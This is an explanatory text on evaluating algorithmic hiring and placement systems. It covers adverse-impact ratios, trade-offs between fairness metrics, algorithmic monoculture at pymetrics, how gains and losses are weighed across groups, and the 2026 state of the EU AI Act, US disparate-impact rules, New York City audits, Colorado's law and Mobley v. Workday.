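Small amounts of inflation are also hard to detect quickly. If 400 people take the second measure each year, the estimated year-to-year change has a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations. Reducing the margin to 0.05, the size of the average two-year gap between state tests and NAEP, would take about 3,000 people a year. A smaller organisation could instead combine several years of results, or look first for larger changes among people close to the cut-off.

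The people whose pay or reputation depends on the score should not be the only ones checking it. In one American experiment, private contractors earned more when pupils' test scores rose, and an outside evaluator discovered that they had taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test. A second measure used to check the score also has to stay free of consequences, because if a school or employer starts to reward good results on it, they will need a third measure to check the second.

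## Weighing gains and losses across groups

Measuring a system's effects usually shows that some people gained and others lost. If most of those who lost belong to one group, an average over everyone hides this. In hiring, American employers usually check for this by comparing the share of applicants they select from each group.

### What unequal selection rates show

Suppose an employer picks 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio of the two selection rates is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, while a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has produced an unusual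 pool of applicants.

The exception for small numbers is important. If the two groups had equal prospects, a gap as wide as 60 of 100 against 40 of 100 would occur only about once in 200 times. If the employer picks 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) ran simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, and the rule often signalled adverse impact even though the underlying groups did not differ.

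The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another keep a benefit, the ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths mark. But people in the second group lose the benefit five times as often.

A ratio of 0.67 shows that the two groups were selected at different rates, but it doesn't explain why. Suppose the job legally requires a licence, which 60 applicants in the first group hold and 40 in the second. A perfectly accurate licence check would then produce this ratio. Under Messick's tracing rule, the gap counts against the score's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Equal rates don't prove that a score is valid, because a lottery would also select both groups at about the same rate without measuring anything.

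The ratio is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for reaching a verdict. The guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) encourage employers to use valid procedures but require no validity study where there is no adverse impact, so a useless test with equal results can go unexamined. Even this limited check may end, since Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

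An overall ratio can also hide differences between jobs. If a system recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women might match. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case at pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data to examine separately showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

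### Equal predictions and unequal lives

Machine-learning researchers use several other measures of fairness. Statistical parity requires a model to make favourable predictions at the same rate for each group. Other measures require equal error rates. These requirements conflict when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

Suppose 50 of 100 pupils in one group will drop out, and 10 of 100 in another. In both groups, a model flags 80 per cent of the future dropouts and 10 per cent of everyone else.

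| | Flagged who would drop out | Flagged who would graduate | All flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 | 5 | 45 | 89% |
| Second group | 8 | 9 | 17 | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but the model flags far more pupils in the first group, and its flags are much less reliable in the second. Changing the cut-offs to equalise either figure would make the error rates unequal. The table also doesn't show whether a flag helps anyone.

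In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) compared a fairness measure with what happens to people afterwards. They used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate an employment service that gives training places first to people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They trained one version of the model without a fairness requirement and pushed another toward equal opportunity, which here means recognising the same share of future long-term unemployed among women as among men. The table gives the percentage who would be out of work for a year.

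| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual records | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 |
| No fairness requirement | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 |
| No fairness requirement, five times the places | 35.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2 | 33.2 | 3.0 |

Women had a higher risk, so the ordinary model gave them more of the places in effective training. The fairness requirement lowered their scores relative to men's and moved some of those places to men. With the existing number of places, the requirement left about 5 more women in every 1,000 unemployed for a year, and 4 fewer men.

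The simulation assumes that the records capture the main reasons caseworkers chose a programme for someone. The figures above also assume that everyone gets the most effective programme with a free place. The differences at existing capacity are small, and Zezulka and Genin did not calculate the uncertainty in them. But the fairness requirements produced a wider gender gap under both priority rules tested and under random assignment. Zezulka and Genin conclude that an agency should forecast what a requirement will do to people before adopting it, though they don't claim that such requirements always do harm.

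Colleges that buy dropout warning systems may have even less control, because the vendor won't let them change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of adjusting such a model's predictions without changing the model itself. They could not experiment on the vendor's live system, so they used a replica they had built. Their results show how the adjustments can fail, but the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems.

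One adjustment was meant to make the model equally good at recognising women and men who would succeed. It reduced the gap from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but only by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling students whom the model failed to flag rose from 56 to 84 per cent among women and from 41 to 73 per cent among men. Another adjustment treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. It made predictions more favourable for international students, who already received better predictions than domestic students, and the share of struggling international students who were not flagged rose from 56 to 77 per cent. A third made the groups' flag rates nearly equal by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have about 100 flagged students for each adviser.

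McConvey and her colleagues call adjustments "fairness theatre" when they improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. Their evidence is about errors, though, and a student who isn't flagged loses something only if advisers would have helped her.

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including its officials and procedures, so it makes little sense to ask whether an algorithm is fair by itself. He cites research on Kentucky, where a pre-trial risk score helped White defendants more than Black defendants. Within the same county, both groups benefited about equally, but judges in mostly White rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the score alone would have missed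 this. He also points out that equal error rates would not address the objection that it is wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed.

There is a good case for fairness metrics, and Narayanan accepts part of it. He thinks they can serve as diagnostics but not as targets, and he credits public pressure over discrimination with some corrections, such as Amazon scrapping a CV screener that was biased against women. Evaluators can also calculate metrics easily from records, without waiting years for outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-care cost score by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

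How well a metric reflects a decision's effects depends on the kind of decision. A job is valuable in itself, so the rate at which an employer hires each group measures something that matters to applicants. Placement in a course is valuable mainly for what follows. In the New York college trial, the algorithm changed some groups' placements much more than others', but pass rates changed little in any group. Narayanan's argument is therefore stronger against using metrics as goals than against using them as warnings, and stronger for placement than for selection.

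### When many employers use the same system

A rejected applicant can usually try elsewhere. If three employers each reject 40 per cent of applicants and decide independently, about 6 per cent of people who apply to all three will be rejected by all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the employers use the same model and cut-off, that figure rises to 40 per cent. Each employer would record the same 40 per cent rejection rate in both cases.

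Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics. Pymetrics usually built a separate model for each client by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees with those of other players. But it stored each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them if the applicant sought another job. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendations, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 42 per cent of applications on average. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3 per cent of people applying for four positions and almost nobody applying for ten would have received no recommendations.

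This is strong evidence that the rejections were correlated, but weaker evidence that sharing a vendor caused the harm. Some people may have been less suited to all the jobs they applied for, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the work. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where the rejections looked independent. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed one reason for several employers to reject the same person.

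The researchers also tested 495 models on 939 real applicants, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only for jobs connected to those they had already sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

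Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared systems exclude more people from work. If three people compete for two jobs, one will go without however many algorithms the employers use. When employers share a ranking, the first employer hires the top-ranked applicant and the second hires the runner-up, so one rejection need not lead to another. A recommendation also does little good for an applicant who never gets a job. Bommasani and colleagues observed only recommendations, so their results don't contradict this argument.

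Even if the number of people without jobs doesn't change, it matters whether the same people stay out of work. One person who is out of work for five years may suffer more than five people who are each out of work for one. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would change its ranking to reflect new qualifications and recent work. That is a reasonable standard for a shared system, but pymetrics seems not to meet it, because it reuses old game results.

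Hedden and Raghavan concede more to a different objection, which is that when employers use separate algorithms with different errors, one may spot a good applicant whom another misses. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two employers can make better hires overall by each using its own, less accurate algorithm than by sharing a more accurate one. Combining many algorithms into a single score might preserve this advantage, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. An employer can't study this from its own records, so evaluators need the vendor's data on how the same people fared at different companies.

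### Why the sum needs values

Suppose an employment service adopts a new score for assigning training. A hundred people gain 10 days of paid work each, and 20 people who would have received training under the old rules lose 40 days each. The table shows three ways to add up these gains and losses.

| How the service counts a day of work | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 1,000 | 800 | +200 |
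| Double if someone loses it | 1,000 | 1,600 | −600 |
| Double for poor people, who are half of those who gain and none of those who lose | 1,500 | 800 | +700 |

The effects on people are the same in every row. There are reasons to count losses more heavily than gains. For instance, someone who loses 40 days may fall behind on her rent, while 10 extra days make life only a little easier for someone else. There are also reasons to give more weight to effects on the poor. Further measurement cannot show which row is right. But an evaluator can report that the total turns negative once a lost day counts more than 1.25 times as much as a gained one, and officials then need only decide whether it should count that much.

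Some policies can be compared without weighing one outcome against another. In their New York bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from simulations that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Either would be an improvement for anyone who wants less of both, but a city would still have to choose how much to reduce each.

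Researchers can also ask the public how to weigh these harms. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a certain time in jail. Judging by their answers, even a short detention is a grave harm, and no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Other methods might give different answers, but this one at least makes the trade-off explicit.

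In a public agency, officials who answer to voters should set the weights, after hearing from those who stand to lose. Having to write the weights into the software does not entitle the people who build the model to choose them. An employer can decide how much to spend on recruiting, but it has an interest in ignoring applicants' losses, so it should not be the only judge of them. Zezulka and Genin say that there is no single correct measure of inequality, which is another reason to publish results for each group before combining them.

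Officials may also not be able to state their weights in advance. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. An evaluator could therefore show officials two or three workable versions of a system, with the gains and losses of each, instead of asking how much they value equality in general.

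Some options should be ruled out before anyone adds up the benefits. Suppose the 20 people in the example lost their work because a system falsely accused them of fraud and gave them no way to appeal. Many people would reject that system even if the net gain were 2,000 days. Narayanan mentions a Dutch scandal over an automated system for accusing people of welfare fraud, which led the government to resign in 2021. In the American case about IQ tests and special classes, Judge Peckham similarly held that a school could not deny a child the chance to improve just because the child was predicted to fail.

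A right to an explanation and an appeal protects people whose losses don't show up in the evaluator's averages, and it can reveal errors that she missed. But explanations and appeals take staff time, so agencies have to decide how thorough an appeal should be. Rights limit which systems an agency may consider, but the agency still has to weigh the gains and losses of those that remain.

### Objections to judging by consequences

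Narayanan argues that technical choices already contain decisions about whose losses matter. This responds to a possible objection that weighing gains and losses across groups makes evaluation political, and that a statistician hired to find out what a system does has no mandate to do it. In 2016, reporters found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered White residents at more than twice the rate of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. A fairness metric can measure the disparity, but it can't determine how much of it a company has a duty to remove.

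This reply shows that leaving consequences out does not make an evaluation neutral. A school that compares dropout models by accuracy has chosen to count a missed dropout and a false alarm equally. The reply does not give the statistician authority to set the weights, and her politics may still influence which effects she looks for. Reporting the measured effects separately from the weights reduces that risk, as does letting people on different sides help choose the outcomes. Opponents can then agree that 20 people lost 40 days each, even if they disagree about whether to keep the system.

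Another objection is that people can argue about consequences endlessly. Listing the outcomes in advance limits the work, and the break-even calculation gives the evaluator a reason to stop. If the service counts every day equally, an overlooked harm would have to exceed 200 days to reverse the result. When nobody can name a plausible harm of that size, further study is unlikely to change the decision. This test works for ordinary disputes, but not for harms that nobody has thought of or that take decades to appear.

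A developer might also complain that evaluators will blame a useful tool for a bad policy. The same forecast of long-term unemployment can lead to opposite decisions. The employment service in Flanders uses its scores to contact high-risk people first. Austria's planned system would give them only limited support, on the grounds that training would help them little. Zezulka and Genin simulated both approaches. With existing capacity and well-matched training, 38.6 per cent of people became long-term unemployed either way, so the simulation did not support Austria's efficiency argument. The gender gap was slightly smaller under the Flemish approach (3.2 points versus 3.4).

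An evaluator can answer the developer by testing the same score under different policies and reporting on the score and its use separately. If the forecasts are accurate and only the Austrian rule does harm, the agency should change the rule and may keep the score. Separate reporting protects a developer whose customer misuses the product, unless the developer designed or advertised it for the harmful use. It also helps little if the agency won't change its policy, because job seekers will then experience only the harmful version.

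## What laws and official guidance require evaluators to show

An agency or employer that won't change a harmful sorting rule may still have to defend it to a regulator or a court. What it must show depends on where it operates, and several of the main laws changed in 2026.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, or assess what level of education a person should receive. In employment, they include systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. A college's placement model and an insurer's CV model would both normally count as high-risk.

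Most of the duties fall on the developer (the "provider" in the Act). Before selling the system, the developer must look for foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. Developers must also record their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and examine the data for biases. Under this rule, the developer of the American health-care score would have had to record that it was using cost to represent illness. But the Act doesn't specify how much evidence such an assumption needs, and developers of education and employment systems generally check their own compliance.

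The user, or deployer, must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, which people it will affect, how it may harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs. A public college would have to write one, but a private insurer hiring claims handlers generally would not.

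This assessment is the closest thing in the Act to a study of consequences, but it is a forecast of harms. The college does not have to compare students in the remedial course with similar students elsewhere or estimate whether anyone benefits.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported when the European Commission proposed a delay. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for the listed high-risk uses, which include education and employment, is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The impact assessment belongs to the same part of the Act, so it moves to that date too. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This could help evaluators, who can't compare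 groups without knowing who belongs to them.

### American rules on employee selection

Four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. If a hiring process has an adverse impact, the guidelines require the employer to show that the process is valid. The employer can use a criterion-related, content or construct validity study. These correspond to the three types of validity that Messick later tried to unite.

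The guidelines require much more evidence about measurement than the AI Act does. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), they list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The employer must produce this evidence even if it bought the test from someone else.

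The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded on 9 June 2026 that these requirements are unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, sex and some other characteristics, and courts have long allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. The office argues that employers who fear such claims will make decisions by race to avoid them. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better.

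On the office's reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. A person who challenges a practice must prove that this particular practice caused the unequal result and that an equally effective alternative would make the result less unequal.

The office has a point about incentives when it notes that an employer often can't tell whether it needs a validity study until it has counted its applicants by group. But its own standard would let an employer use a test that predicts nothing, as long as the test has some plausible connection with the job. The standard also leaves rejected applicants to compare the test with alternatives, and they usually have neither the scores nor the performance records to do so.

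The DOJ opinion is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. Since 1991, Title VII has required an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", and courts will decide how much evidence that takes.

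Federal agencies are already following the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed the guidelines from its hiring rules, but it still requires agencies to base hiring practices on a sound analysis of the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, Law360 reported.

In July the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending a yearly report on employees' sex, race and ethnicity, which companies with at least 100 workers have had to file since 1966. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency considers the data unnecessary and the burden on employers too great. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't show how a hiring test treated each group, but they can help identify employers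 to examine.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must notify candidates and publish a summary of an independent audit of the tool done within the past year. The audit covers only rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor reports the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

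The law sets no pass mark, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the score predicts good work. Comparing how many men and women score above the median can also miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43.

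Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Most did not suggest a breach of the four-fifths rule, but many tools could have breached it once missing demographic data were taken into account. In a hypothetical case, 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and only 20 of them advance. If all 100 are women, the women's rate falls to about 37 per cent and the ratio to 0.73.

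The audit may not describe the employer's own applicants. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that the rules sometimes let an auditor use data from other employers, and that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that over 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. The city's enforcement hasn't settled which employers needed one either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling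 of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The federal changes may cause another problem, because the city's rules take their sex and race categories from the report that the EEOC wants to abolish.

### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and would have required annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that its replacement, SB 26-189, drops both requirements. The new law keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

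The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, developers must give users technical documentation, and users must tell people about the tool and explain adverse outcomes. An explanation may help an applicant find an error in her record, but she can't learn from it whether people like her do better or worse because of the tool.

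The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed disclosure rules by the same date.

### Mobley v. Workday

Employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate. Workday answered that it was not his prospective employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the case continue on the theory that a vendor can be liable as its customers' agent. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants to bring an age discrimination claim together.

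Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. The age claim was still pending in November, by which time more than 15,000 people had joined it. The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not address age.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the applicants' motion to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability discrimination, and asked the court to break up the group that has joined the age claim. Workday says it made none of the decisions, because customers choose which features to switch on and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the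 applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained do not include it. The court has made no findings on these points and will hear both sides' motions on 9 March 2027.

People who join a lawsuit like the one against Workday have nearly all been rejected or ignored, so their statements would look alike whether or not the tool had any effect. This weakens Workday's argument that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. A useful comparison would need the age and result of every applicant at both sets of employers. If nobody recorded applicants' ages, a real effect could be impossible to prove.

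### Guidance from NIST

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system. It defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Testers likewise hold that validity belongs to a particular use of a test, not to the test itself. But the organisation using the system writes the requirements, so a college that requires only accurate predictions can validate its model without studying its students' progress. It would have to measure pass rates if it required them to improve.

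NIST has since turned to how organisations should design their evaluations. It published an outline for a possible standard on testing AI (NIST, 2025), and in August 2026 it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation puts the system through "events" that each produce data on a concept it wants to measure. A school could make pupils' later results one of those concepts, or it could measure only held-out accuracy. Public comment on the draft closed on 6 October.

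### What falls between developer and user

Suppose a public college in Europe buys a placement model in 2028. The developer knows how the model works and has tested it on records from 20 other colleges. The college chooses the cut-off, runs the remedial course and records the grades. The developer reports an accuracy figure, and the college writes its impact assessment and appoints someone to oversee the system. Both can meet these duties without finding out whether the remedial course helps low scorers.

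The developer couldn't find out alone, because it neither assigns the students nor holds their grades. The AI Act requires it to monitor its system after sale, partly with data from users, but this monitoring is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act. The college could run the comparison but isn't required to. Even if it tries, it may not know that the developer changed the model halfway through the year.

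Only a vendor such as pymetrics can see when many of its customers reject the same people. It has little reason to check, especially if it says its customers make the decisions.

A contract can close part of this gap. The college could require the developer to store every score with the version of the model that produced it, and to give notice before any change. The college would record each placement, any override of the model, and the student's later results. The contract would also specify who compares the two courses and who pays. The Validity Case divides the evidence in a similar way, but no regime here requires one.

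None of these laws or guidance documents requires proof that the people placed are better off. This omission is easier to defend for selection than for placement, but even the AI Act, which covers course placement directly, does not require a college to test its claim that remedial students benefit from their placement.

| Regime | Evidence required | Who produces it | When | Proof of benefit to those placed? |
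|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, data quality, assumptions about measurement, foreseeable harms | Developer; public bodies and providers of public services also assess harms | Before sale or first use, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Uniform Guidelines | A validity study linking the test to the job | Employer | When there is adverse impact; the EEOC proposes to rescind them | No |
| New York City | Rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Employer, through an independent auditor | Within a year before use, since July 2023 | No |
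| Colorado | Documentation, notices and explanations | Developer and user | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed | No |
| Disparate-impact lawsuits, such as Mobley | A group difference caused by a particular practice, then a justification for it | Applicants first, then the employer and possibly the vendor | After someone sues | No |
| NIST guidance | Evidence that the system meets the requirements of its intended use | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary | Only if the organisation makes benefit a requirement |
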